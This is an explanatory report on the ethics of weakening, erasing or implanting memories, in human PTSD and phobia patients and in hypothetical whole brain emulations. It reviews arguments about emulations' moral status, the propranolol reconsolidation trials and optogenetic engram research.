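# The Ethics of Changing or Erasing Memories in Humans and in Emulated Minds

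## Memory, ways of changing it, and what an emulation is

Memory modification is any deliberate change to what someone remembers or to how the memory feels. Drugs and therapy can already weaken some memories, and for about two decades philosophers have argued over when people should use these methods. Part of that argument now concerns emulations, which do not exist yet. An emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as the brain's owner would. Its memories would be data on a computer, which somebody could in principle edit, save and restore.

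Suppose a stranger assaulted Ruth three years ago. She sleeps badly and no longer goes out after dark, so she asks a psychiatrist to erase the memory. The psychiatrist can offer treatment for her fear but cannot erase the memory. Trakas reports in *Ethics and Memory*, an overview of the field, that no current technique selectively and reliably erases a specific human memory. If erasure became available, Ruth would have to consider what else she might lose with the memory, whether a court might need her testimony, and whether she would later want the memory back.

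Suppose that after the assault Ruth let a laboratory scan her brain, and the laboratory runs an emulation built from the scan. The emulation remembers the same street and the same man, reports the same nightmares, and makes the same request to the engineer who runs the computer. The engineer may be able to do what the psychiatrist could not, and may keep a copy from before the edit. The engineer could also make the edit without asking. The emulation raises all the questions that Ruth's case did, and a new one about whether there is anyone in the computer whom the edit could help or wrong.

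### Kinds of memory and kinds of change

Glannon's *The Neuroethics of Memory* distinguishes working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and procedural memory holds skills such as cycling; neither is the source of Ruth's trouble. Episodic memory is memory of an event one lived through, as when Ruth recalls the footsteps behind her. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as the date of the attack, which she would know just as well from reading the police file. Emotional memory is the learned feeling that an event leaves attached to a place, a person or a sound. Ruth's pulse climbs at footsteps even on days when she isn't thinking about the assault.

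A request to "take the memory out" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean removing only Ruth's recollection of the scene, only her fear, or both. Even with both gone, she might still know that the event happened to her.

*Dampening* weakens the emotion attached to a memory but keeps its factual content. After dampening, Ruth can describe the attack to a friend without shaking. *Erasure* removes a memory, so the person can no longer recall the event. After erasure, Ruth reads her own police statement as if a stranger had made it. *Implantation* adds a memory of something that never happened to the person. After implantation, Ruth remembers a passer-by who stopped the man before he touched her.

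*Rollback* is possible only with emulations. An operator stops the emulation and restarts it from an earlier saved state, and it loses everything since then. If it was saved on Monday night and restarted from that file on Thursday morning, it would remember nothing from Tuesday or Wednesday. Rollback would not help Ruth's emulation, because she was scanned after the assault and every saved state includes the memory of it. The engineer would have to edit the memory itself.

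### Emulation, snapshot and copy

The usual method for making an emulation comes from Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes at length. Engineers scan the structure of one particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware. The model has to be faithful enough that its internal causal structure is essentially that of the original. The engineers don't need a theory of how fear or recollection works, because they copy the brain's parts and expect a mind to result. Sandberg leaves open whether it would. The answer depends partly on philosophy (whether minds are physical, and whether the organisation of a brain is enough for one) and partly on facts about brains, such as whether a scanner can detect everything that matters.

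A *snapshot* is a stored, inactive record of an emulation's complete state at one moment. A *copy* is a second running emulation, started from the same state, that then has its own experiences. If the engineer starts Ruth's emulation twice from one snapshot, then an hour later the two emulations have the same childhood and the same assault in their past, but a different last hour. Erasing the memory of the assault from one leaves it in the other. How many minds this arrangement contains is unsettled. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of expert forecasts, considered giving their respondents a rule for telling one digital mind from another, but left it out partly because they struggled to find a suitable one.

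### Two senses in which the ethics could differ

Someone who claims that editing an emulation is morally different from editing a person may mean that different principles apply to them. On that view, Ruth's consent matters and the emulation's does not, because they are different kinds of being. Or they may mean that the same principles apply to both but lead to different conclusions because the facts differ.

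The same principle can have different implications for a brain and an emulation because the facts differ. The principle that nobody should change a mind irreversibly when a reversible change would serve counts heavily against erasing memories from Ruth's brain. It counts much less against erasing them from an emulation with a stored snapshot, since the engineer can restore the earlier state. Other facts can justify stricter treatment of emulations. As Sandberg observes, anybody with access to the computer can erase or change the data that make up an emulation, so a rule that consent must be free of pressure would call for stronger safeguards there than in a clinic.

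Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that two beings with the same moral status need not be treated the same. A hospital may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient rather than an older one because the younger has more to gain, without thinking that the older patient counts for less. They suggest that digital minds may similarly need different rules about reproduction because they are easy to copy.

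A rule from the human debate can serve as a test case. Liao and Sandberg (2008) conclude in *The normativity of memory modification* that individuals may decide for themselves about changing their memories, as long as they do not harm others or themselves in certain ways and have no prima facie duty (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) to retain the memory. Since the rule does not mention neurons, it could apply to emulations word for word. The answers could still be unfamiliar, because what harms an emulation, and whom its forgetting would harm, may be unlike anything in the human case. Whether the rule applies at all depends on the emulation's moral status.

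### The argument from equal mental properties

To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake, so that one can be wronged. The argument that emulations have the same status as people is short:

1. Moral status depends on mental properties.
2. A faithful emulation has the same mental properties as its original.
3. So a faithful emulation has the same moral status as its original.

If the conclusion holds, the principles that protect Ruth's memories protect the emulation's too, and any remaining difference has to come from the facts.

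Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, support the first premise by arguing that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Otherwise, ethics would be arbitrary. They leave open which differences are relevant. Followers of Kant would look to rational capacities, utilitarians would look to pleasure and pain, and other accounts add social relationships. None of these accounts counts the material a being is made of as a relevant difference. Bostrom and Shulman state the same idea as a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they run on.

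They allow for exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, so a pet or a human baby may count for more than its own capacities would warrant. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced that human could easily have produced a typical one. As Bostrom and Shulman describe them, both theories raise the status of beings whose own capacities fall short. Neither gives a reason to lower the status of an emulation with all the faculties of an adult. A strand of environmental ethics poses a sharper challenge, since it holds that moral standing belongs to whatever arose naturally. That would exclude the emulation, but the view has the drawback of giving standing to microorganisms while denying it to something that remembers Ruth's life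 and asks for help.

The second premise is harder to establish. Bostrom and Shulman accept it because they think conscious experience depends on the right computational structure and processes, whatever the material. The best-known argument for that view comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. If a surgeon replaced Ruth's neurons one by one with chips that acted on their neighbours just as the old neurons did, she would go on talking exactly as before. If chips could not support experience, at some stage her pain would fade or vanish while she went on insisting that it was as bad as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose faculties work properly could be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that the chips would support experience.

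In the honours thesis *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, Gidney does not think this settles the matter, because experience might change without its owner noticing. Gidney argues that only someone who has already rejected dualism, the view that experience is something beyond the physical, can justifiably call that absurd. Gidney adds that an emulation matches a brain only down to the level of whole neurons, so even a sound argument about exact functional duplicates would not quite apply to it.

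### The objection from consciousness

A program that models a brain may feel nothing, just as a program that models a storm makes nothing wet. Chomanski reports a more specific version of this objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. If so, the brain's particular hardware would be essential to consciousness. To have any chance of being conscious, an emulation would then have to reproduce the brain in much finer detail than its proponents plan, perhaps below the level of the single neuron.

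*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies to the storm comparison. It argues that calling a machine a simulation of a brain describes how an outside observer maps one onto the other. The machine may also have the brain's causal organisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. This seems right, but the paper's formal result, that consciousness carries over from brain to machine, assumes that consciousness depends on that kind of organisation, which is the assumption Mandelbaum doubts.

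Gidney doubts that evidence could resolve the dispute. People attribute consciousness to other creatures partly because of their behaviour and partly because of their nervous systems. Birds, for example, provide both kinds of evidence, but an emulation of Ruth behaves like her without having neurons.

If the objection is right, an edit to an emulation matters only to other people. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) gives the example of someone kicking over a little pyramid of pebbles that you stacked, which may wrong you but doesn't wrong the pyramid. Erasing the assault from an unconscious emulation could still wrong the living Ruth, whose private history the file contains, or a court that wanted the record. Such interests can be weighty. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson proposes that the law treat deleting the last copy of an emulation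 as murder because it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experiences, a reason that doesn't depend on the emulation's inner life. This reason wouldn't apply if a backup existed.

Even if an emulation is not conscious, one can dispute the conclusion that what happens to it matters only to others. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whose argument Gidney examines, describes a man called Phenumb who pursues goals but feels nothing when he reaches or misses them. Carruthers thinks Phenumb still deserves sympathy when he fails, because the harm lies almost entirely in failing to get what he wants, rather than in how it feels. By that reasoning, an engineer has some obligation to an emulation that wants to be rid of a memory, even if it feels nothing. Gidney rejects this view, and most of the experts whom Caviola and Saad consulted doubted that a computer system could have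 welfare without experience.

### Sandberg's principle of caution

Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, and no easy way to show it, so he would presume that an emulation has the mental properties of its original and treat it accordingly. Gidney cites this rule as the "Principle of assuming the most". In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said experimenters should treat an emulated mouse as if it could feel what a real one feels, and give it virtual painkillers or leave the pain systems out. He also said that even if people doubt whether human emulations feel or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do". Bostrom makes a similar argument with a story about two pest exterminators who are about to release gas into a sealed building when one of them hears what might be a knock from inside, or might be the wind. It would be reckless to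 go ahead on the grounds that nobody is sure someone is inside.

Gidney objects that this treats a doubtful case as certain, which medicine has not done. Before brain scans could reveal an inner life in comatose patients, hospitals kept them alive but often withheld painkillers that other patients needed, and ended life support when recovery seemed impossible. The objection is fair where caution uses up something scarce, but it is weaker against a step such as keeping a snapshot before an edit, which would presumably take few resources compared with running the emulation.

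Caution is also less useful to the engineer than to the exterminators, for whom waiting is obviously safe. The engineer has no such option, because if Ruth's emulation is conscious, refusing the edit may leave someone in pain and making it may damage someone. The presumption therefore doesn't settle which to choose. It only rules out quickly dismissing the emulation as just software, so the engineer owes the emulation the same deliberation that the psychiatrist owes Ruth.

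How much credence to give the presumption depends partly on expert opinion. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, forecasters and academics such as philosophers. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle, 73% likely that somebody will create one, and 50% likely that this will happen by 2050. The median estimate that some brain simulations could have experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But respondents thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (50%) than a brain simulation (15%).

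The authors warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Consistent with this, the median estimated probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among researchers who study digital minds and 15% among professional forecasters, though only seven forecasters took part. A later survey, mainly about consciousness in infants, suggests more caution. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 39% of its respondents picked future AI systems as a group with some conscious members, and 6% picked current ones. These figures are shares of respondents, not degrees of confidence, and the question was not about emulations, so they do not contradict the 88%.

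None of this establishes that an emulation would be conscious. This report still focuses on the conscious case, because only a conscious emulation could itself feel relief, be harmed or give consent. From here on, "emulation" means a conscious emulation unless otherwise stated.

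## Treating trauma by weakening or erasing memories

Ruth's psychiatrist cannot erase her memory of the assault but might be able to weaken the fear attached to it. One much-studied method combines a few minutes of deliberate recall with propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure and migraine. It has done well in some trials but no better than a placebo in others. These results matter ethically because the main argument for changing a traumatic memory is that it relieves suffering, which supports a treatment only if it brings relief.

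### Reconsolidation

Reconsolidation is the process by which the brain stores a recalled memory again. In Ruth's case it would go roughly like this:

1. A reminder, such as footsteps behind her, brings the fear memory back.
2. Events then differ from what the memory led her to expect. The footsteps belong to a nurse, and nobody attacks her. Researchers call this mismatch a prediction error.
3. The mismatch makes the memory unstable, so that it is open to change.
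4. Her brain makes new proteins, which stabilise the memory again.

According to the review *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, most research has looked for drugs that stop the memory from stabilising. *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* puts the period when the memory is unstable at a few hours, so there is little time to act.

Propranolol blocks receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that helps the brain store emotional memories. *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers think the drug hinders protein production indirectly, by inhibiting molecules that noradrenaline would otherwise stimulate. How this works in people remains unclear. A therapist gives the drug shortly before or after the patient recalls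 the memory, hoping to dampen the memory so that it is stored again with less fear attached.

In exposure therapy, the standard treatment for many fears, the patient faces what she fears until she learns that it is safe. On the dominant account, this lesson is a new memory that competes with the old fear, and the old fear can return with time, under stress, or in a place unlike the clinic. Interfering with reconsolidation would instead change the old fear, which should make relapse less likely.

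Peters and colleagues point out that no biological marker shows, in a living person, that a memory has become unstable, so researchers have to infer it from how the fear changes afterwards. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when a trial fails, defenders of the hypothesis can always suggest that the recall session never made the memory unstable.

### Propranolol in the hours after a trauma

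In 2002, the psychiatrist Roger Pitman and his colleagues tried a simpler approach, giving propranolol within hours of a traumatic event to interfere with the first storage of the memory. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled 41 emergency patients with a raised heart rate, who took propranolol or a placebo four times a day for ten days and then tapered off. A month after the trauma, 6 of 20 patients in the placebo group had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1 of 10 in the propranolol group. At three months, the figures were 2 of 15 and 1 of 11. The groups were so small that one more case would have doubled the propranolol group's rate.

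Later trials were largely inconclusive. In a French study of 19 people, 1 of 11 who took propranolol had PTSD two months later, compared with 3 of 8 who took nothing. In an American trial with higher doses, the drug reduced bodily reactions to reminders of the trauma, but only among participants who had taken it reliably, a comparison the researchers had not originally planned. Taking propranolol soon after a trauma would not help Ruth, whose assault was three years ago.

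### Propranolol with recall in PTSD

The psychologist Alain Brunet and his colleagues ran the first trial for people in Ruth's position. *Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD*, a review, describes how 19 patients with chronic PTSD went over their trauma and immediately afterwards took either propranolol (nine patients) or a placebo (ten). A week later, the propranolol group had weaker physical reactions than the placebo group when they imagined the event. The trial didn't show whether their lives had improved. Since every patient had recalled the trauma, it also couldn't show whether the drug would have worked without the recall.

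Brunet (2018) reports a later, larger trial in *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*. Once a week for six weeks, 60 adults with long-standing PTSD took propranolol or a placebo, waited 90 minutes, and then spent a short session on a written account of their trauma. At the end, clinicians rated symptoms 11.5 points lower with propranolol than with the placebo, and patients' own ratings were also better with the drug. But NEJM Journal Watch notes that only 15 patients in each group completed the full protocol.

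Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues (2021), in *Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD*, repeated the procedure with 66 adults in three French hospitals and had far fewer dropouts. Patients wrote a page in the present tense about the worst moments of the event, and in later weeks read it to a therapist. Scores on a 17-to-85 symptom scale fell by 17.1 points with propranolol and 18.9 with placebo. A week after treatment ended, 61% of the propranolol group and 66% of the placebo group no longer had PTSD.

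The two trials differ mainly in how much the placebo patients improved. Brunet's improved by only 5 points on the same scale, while most of Roullet's recovered. Roullet and colleagues suggest that six rounds of recall may have worked as exposure therapy, though they find this surprising because each session lasted only three to ten minutes. They also mention the safe setting and the sympathetic staff as possible explanations.

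Roullet and colleagues did find one hint that propranolol might help. Among the patients with the most severe symptoms, scores kept falling for three months after treatment in the propranolol group but rose in the placebo group. However, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly at the end of those months, and the comparison was exploratory, so the result is a reason to run another trial but not to prescribe the drug. Roullet and colleagues also cite a study of veterans by Wood and colleagues, in which propranolol made no significant difference, with or without recall.

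Propranolol takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak concentration in the blood, so both trials gave it before the recall session. Even a clear success would therefore not have shown that the drug disrupts reconsolidation, because it might only have made patients calmer while they talked.

### Spider fear

Fear of spiders is easier to study because a researcher can bring a spider into the room. Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam began with fears that volunteers had learned in the laboratory. In several experiments, volunteers who took propranolol shortly before or after being reminded of the fear later startled less, although they still knew what to expect. The effect is unreliable, however. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports an experiment from the same laboratory in which the drug had no effect, perhaps because the volunteers had barely learned the fear.

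Marieke Soeter and Kindt then tested people with a real fear of spiders but not a clinical phobia. As Peters and colleagues recount, participants faced a tarantula for two minutes and then took propranolol. Afterwards they approached spiders they had previously avoided, and the change lasted a year. People who took a placebo after seeing the tarantula did not improve, and neither did people who took propranolol without seeing it. These results fit reconsolidation, which predicts that neither the drug nor the recall is enough alone.

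Peters, Kindt and colleagues tested the method on 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia. Each participant stood before an open terrarium containing a tarantula, with their hands on a glass box in front of it, while a researcher sprayed the tarantula to make it move. Within five minutes, participants took propranolol or a placebo. The placebo group and one propranolol group faced spiders again two days later, and a second propranolol group did so after four weeks. The researchers counted how many steps of a graded task, such as touching the tarantula, each person would complete.

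After two days, propranolol had no convincing advantage. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was 1.5 in the drug's favour, close to no evidence. Over the whole year, however, people who took propranolol and encountered spiders again after two days approached the tarantula more than the placebo group did, with a Bayes factor of about 35. Those who waited four weeks did no better than the placebo group.

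This casts some doubt on the idea that a pill can neutralise a fear. If the drug had already weakened the memory, meeting a spider after four weeks should have worked as well as meeting one after two days. Peters and colleagues suggest that patients must also discover soon afterwards that they can cope. This finding is tentative too, because the advantage appeared later than the team had predicted and only 51 participants returned in person after a year. Heart rate and blood pressure fell no further with propranolol than with the placebo, so the team could not show that the drug had taken physical effect.

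Studies of propranolol for other fears have also been disappointing. Peters and colleagues cite one on fear of public speaking in which the drug did not reliably work better than a placebo, and *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* found no difference between patients who took propranolol around dental treatment and those who took a placebo.

### What current treatments can do

Some researchers use transcranial magnetic stimulation instead of a drug, holding a coil against the head to alter activity in the brain beneath it. Guevara and Muñoz (2026), in *Disembodied neurorights*, list it among existing ways of changing memory. They cite a 2020 study in which Borgomaneri and colleagues reported that stimulation over the prefrontal cortex disrupted the reconsolidation of a fear memory and stopped the fear from returning. This finding concerns the fear response, and a person whose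 fear has weakened may still remember everything that happened.

The most favourable recent summary is the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues. They pooled seven trials with 251 participants and calculated a relative risk of 0.65 in propranolol's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.93. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines trials that tried to prevent PTSD with trials that treated it, and one trial compared propranolol with an antidepressant instead of a placebo. The review also describes the late improvement in Roullet's most severe patients as if the whole propranolol group had shown it. Li and colleagues call the evidence inadequate to establish propranolol as a reliable treatment. A phase 3 trial of propranolol with recall in children should provide more data. DataLookout's *Treatment of Pediatric Post-traumatic Stress Disorder With Memory Reactivation*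 lists the trial as recruiting, with completion due in September 2027.

None of these treatments reliably erases a chosen memory, though some papers on ethics suggest otherwise. Yang (2025), in *The problem of moral obligation to preserve or erase memories*, classes propranolol among "memory erasure technologies", and Tan and Lim (2020), in *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies*, say that it has led to erased memories. But Roullet's patients read accounts of their trauma aloud every week, and at most they lost some of the fear. That may be all most people want. *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation*, a study in mice, remarks that most patients would rather stop being bothered by their memories than have them erased.

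Elsey and Kindt argue in *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation* that ethical concerns about changing memories should start from what current research can do. Anyone who follows that advice has to ask whether each argument supports dampening memories, erasing them, or both.

### The argument from relief

The case for treating Ruth by changing her memory goes as follows:

1. Severe suffering is bad for the person who undergoes it.
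2. Her memory of the assault sustains her severe suffering.
3. Changing the memory is the least harmful way to relieve it.
4. So changing the memory is permissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if Ruth also agrees to the treatment and it wrongs no one else, such as a court that needs her evidence. We assume here that both conditions are met and discuss them in later sections.

Hardly anyone would deny that severe suffering is bad. PTSD brings intrusive memories, constant alertness and emotional numbness, and Li and colleagues report that more than 90% of patients sleep badly. It also affects others, since, as Yang notes, numb and detached people find it hard to care for anyone else. But someone might deny that every painful feeling is a harm to remove. Tan and Lim take from Aristotle the idea that a good life includes feeling fear or anger to the right degree and on the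 right occasions. Their example is a soldier whose terror at loud bangs fits a war zone but not the city he returns to. Similarly, it is reasonable for Ruth to have some fear of dark streets, but never going out after dark is far more caution than she needs to stay safe. The first premise therefore holds if it is limited to severe suffering.

The claim that the memory sustains the suffering is less straightforward, because "the memory" can mean several things. Most of Roullet's patients no longer had the diagnosis but could still recount the event, so remembering what happened is not enough to sustain the illness. The learned fear and people's beliefs about themselves seem to matter more. Peters and colleagues think that phobic people hold beliefs such as "I can't cope with spiders", which change only when they find themselves coping. Ruth may similarly believe she would be helpless if anyone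 approached her.

The premise therefore supports dampening better than erasure, which might even leave Ruth worse off. If a future drug removed her recollection of the scene but left the learned fear in place, her pulse would still rise when she heard footsteps, but she would no longer know why. Tan and Lim similarly say of anxiety in general that learned associations trigger the body's alarm response regardless of what a person rationally knows.

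Whether changing the memory is the least harmful remedy depends on the alternatives, which leave plenty of room for improvement. Talking therapies that focus on the trauma can bring remission, but Roullet and colleagues say that the benefits decline over time and that therapists are scarce. They cite a study of community treatment for anxiety in which fewer than 5% of patients received exposure therapy. The usual antidepressants fail to help 43% of PTSD patients adequately and work only slightly better than a placebo.

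Propranolol has not yet been shown to work better than a placebo when patients recall the trauma. Its risks in these trials were modest. In Roullet's study, two people left because of side effects, one with a slow pulse and the other with insomnia. But if recall with a placebo works as well, even a small risk brings no added benefit. On present evidence, the least harmful remedy may be to have patients recall the trauma briefly in sympathetic company, without the drug. Such a session can change how a memory feels, which makes it memory modification in this report's sense. An objection to all dampening of memories would therefore apply to ordinary psychotherapy too. Few critics would welcome that result, so an objection to the drug has to rest on something specific to drugs.

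Doctors cannot yet weigh the harms of erasing traumatic memories, because no such treatment exists. The laboratory technique that comes closest in precision, optogenetics, requires permanent genetic changes to neurons. Robillard and Illes (2016) warn in *Manipulating Memories* that exaggerated reports of progress raise false hopes and encourage people to adopt unproven treatments early. Such reports would also harm a patient who stopped a helpful therapy to wait for memory erasure.

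The argument from relief therefore allows Ruth's psychiatrist to offer dampening, especially if standard therapy has failed her and she understands how uncertain the benefit is. It would allow erasure only if erasure became safe and helped her in a way that dampening could not.

### The growth that painful memories make possible

Some people come to see the worst event of their lives as the start of something good. Ruth might one day volunteer on a helpline for victims of assault and feel that what happened to her had made her useful to them. Psychologists call a life story in which suffering leads to a good outcome a *redemption sequence*. Przemysław Zawadzki and Agnieszka Adamczyk argue, in a passage that Guevara and Muñoz quote, that people who remove a painful memory or dampen its emotion might lose the chance to see their life this way. They also fear that this could weaken a patient's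 sense of agency, meaning her belief that she can control herself and make her own decisions.

There is some evidence of this kind of growth. Yang cites research on young refugees in the Netherlands who strengthened their sense of control as they dealt with past trauma, and on survivors of a long civil war who came to care more about others. But these findings concern people who did grow, so they don't show that a particular patient will, or that she would grow less with treatment.

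Yang mainly replies that the objection asks too much of people who are ill. PTSD uses up the psychological resources needed to turn a trauma into a meaningful story. Someone who merely survives, with a barely coherent story, has not grown in any morally important sense. Yang also rejects the social version of the objection, which holds that communities become more resilient when their members keep traumatic memories. No research has established that this benefit outweighs relief, and Yang quotes critics who call it "cruel and exploitative" to want suffering martyrs among us.

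This reply is convincing against anyone who would refuse Ruth treatment for the sake of her growth, but less convincing as a reason for Ruth herself to ignore the possibility of growth. She might reasonably postpone treatment if she felt that she was starting to make sense of the assault, or choose it now because she had slept badly for three years and wanted relief.

The objection is also stronger against erasure than against dampening. Erasure would prevent a redemption sequence, because Ruth cannot draw meaning from an event she doesn't remember. Dampening might make one possible. If she could think about the assault without panic, she could better work out what it meant to her and help someone else through the same thing. The worry about agency also seems weaker for dampening. People in the spider study seem to have gained confidence by finding that they could approach what they feared,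 and a drug that made the first approach easier could add to their sense of control.

One complication is that patients might credit the pill instead of themselves. Peters and colleagues mention an experiment by Siegel and Peterson with people afraid of spiders. Those who falsely believed they had taken propranolol approached a tarantula more than those who knew they had taken a placebo. Belief in the drug apparently made them more confident. That confidence might not last once they learned the truth, so a therapist who wants it to last has reason to make sure patients notice what they did without the drug's help.

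### Treating ordinary distress as disease

Another worry is that people will use treatments for severe trauma to relieve ordinary unhappiness. Robillard and Illes mention the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, whose main character has his memories erased to ease a broken heart. If a clinic offered this, people might come to see heartbreak as a disorder and those who endure it as untreated patients.

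The argument from relief does not support the clinic, because it applies to severe suffering. The trials were also limited to severe cases. Roullet and colleagues admitted only people who had had PTSD for at least three months and whose symptoms passed a set score. Severity matters, according to Guevara and Muñoz, because a large expected benefit can justify a risk that a small one cannot. An intervention for milder distress would therefore have to be safer.

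The worry is strongest for preventive treatment, because doctors must act before they know who will fall ill. In Pitman's placebo group, 14 of the 20 patients assessed after a month did not have PTSD, so most people who take a preventive drug would have managed without it. A ten-day course of a familiar beta-blocker might still be justified to protect the minority, if it worked. Erasing every emergency patient's memory of the trauma would not be, because most of them would lose part of their past to avoid an illness they were never going to get.

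Medical treatment can also draw attention away from causes outside the patient. Suppose Ruth avoids going out at night partly because her street is unlit and the man who attacked her still lives nearby. Her fear partly reflects a real danger, so dampening it might make her feel better but leave her less safe, while the council puts off repairing the lights. This is a reason to make the street safer as well, but it doesn't justify withholding treatment for nightmares that better lighting would not stop.

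None of this draws a sharp line between illness and ordinary distress. A strict diagnostic threshold also has a drawback, because someone who scores one point below it may suffer nearly as much as someone who just meets it. How far such a person may decide for herself depends on the ethics of consent, not on her diagnosis.

### The argument applied to an emulation

The first premise carries over unchanged. If the emulation has the same nightmares as Ruth, its suffering is as bad as hers.

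The claim that the memory sustains the suffering should also hold for emulations, though their virtual bodies add an uncertainty. Guevara and Muñoz argue that the body takes part in memory through such things as adrenal hormones, breathing and the sense of one's own heartbeat. An emulation has a racing heart only if its engineers have modelled one. If its virtual body is crude, the emulation might feel less fear than Ruth when it remembers the assault, or might feel a fear that it can't calm by slowing its breath. An engineer would have to find out which before deciding to change the memory, since the fault might be in the virtual body.

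The largest differences are in the remedies, although some human treatments would still be available. A faithful emulation should respond to a therapist much as Ruth would, and if the model includes noradrenaline receptors and the chemistry of reconsolidation, an engineer could imitate propranolol by blocking the simulated receptors during recall. The engineer could also make the emulation's virtual streets well lit and empty of strangers, which no council could do for Ruth's real streets. Direct editing would be another option, but it would have to be less harmful than these alternatives, not just quicker.

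Editing an emulation's memories may be safer than treating a human's in some ways and riskier in others. An operator could undo a mistake by restoring a snapshot, but nobody has run a clinical trial on an emulation, and editing a memory directly could do damage that a beta-blocker cannot. The worry about erasing ordinary distress is also stronger for emulations. When edits are easy and seem reversible, an operator may be tempted to remove boredom or grief along with trauma.

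Copying would let researchers test a treatment on two identical minds, which is impossible with human patients. Roullet and Brunet compared different patients and got different results, perhaps because their placebo groups had such different experiences. An engineer could start two emulations of Ruth from one snapshot, dampen the memory in only one, and see which slept better. The comparison would be far cleaner than any trial with 66 people. But one emulation would undergo an untested treatment, and the other would keep having nightmares for the sake of the experiment. The engineer would need the same justification as a doctor who gives a suffering patient a placebo.

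## How a memory in an emulation could be edited or rolled back

An engineer who agreed to erase the memory of the assault from Ruth's emulation could read and change every number in the model. The numbers aren't labelled by memory, so the engineer would first have to work out which ones store this one. Neuroscientists know only part of what the engineer would need to do that.

### Where the brain keeps a memory

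Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an *engram*. Long-term engrams don't seem to depend on continuous brain activity. In one surgical procedure, doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Long-term engrams must therefore lie in something that persists without activity, such as the connections between neurons. Short-term recall probably does depend on activity, so a scan of a preserved brain might lose the person's memory of their last few moments. A snapshot of a running emulation would keep that memory because it records activity as well as structure.

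*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than of molecular details inside cells. They disagreed about how detailed a record would be needed to read out a memory. They were also asked how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Fewer than one in eight of those invited took part, so the split may be different across the whole field.

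Some of the doubters' reasons apply less to emulations. When the researchers asked what a static record of a brain might lack, respondents most often chose measurements of changing neural activity, followed by information about the animal's experiences and mental states. An engineer could get both from an emulation by recording its activity and asking what it is thinking about.

### A false memory and a changed feeling

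The most direct evidence about where a particular memory is stored comes from optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) describe how their group gave mice a false memory. They altered the mice so that active neurons would become sensitive to blue light only when the mice's food contained no doxycycline, an antibiotic. By changing the food, they could choose which experience to label.

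1. A mouse on antibiotic-free food explored a harmless box, A. The neurons active in its dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, became sensitive to light.
2. The researchers put the antibiotic back in the food, so later experiences labelled no more neurons.
3. They moved the mouse to a different box, B, and gave it electric shocks while shining light on the labelled neurons. The shocks therefore came while the neurons for box A were firing.
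4. They returned the mouse to box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to it.

The mice froze, which is a sign of fear. They froze little in an unfamiliar third box, so they had not become afraid of everything. But the procedure also affected a true memory. In box B, where they had received shocks, these mice froze less than mice that had been shocked without the light.

This is implantation only in a limited sense. Ramirez and colleagues point out that they linked an existing memory of a box to a real shock rather than building a memory from nothing. They also leave open whether the mouse recalls an event or has learned to associate the box with pain. Giving Ruth a memory of a passer-by who stopped her attacker would require far more.

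The procedure worked in the dentate gyrus but failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. Exploring a box activates 2–6% of neurons in the dentate gyrus but 40–70% in CA1, and switching on so many cells at once may not recreate the memory of one particular place.

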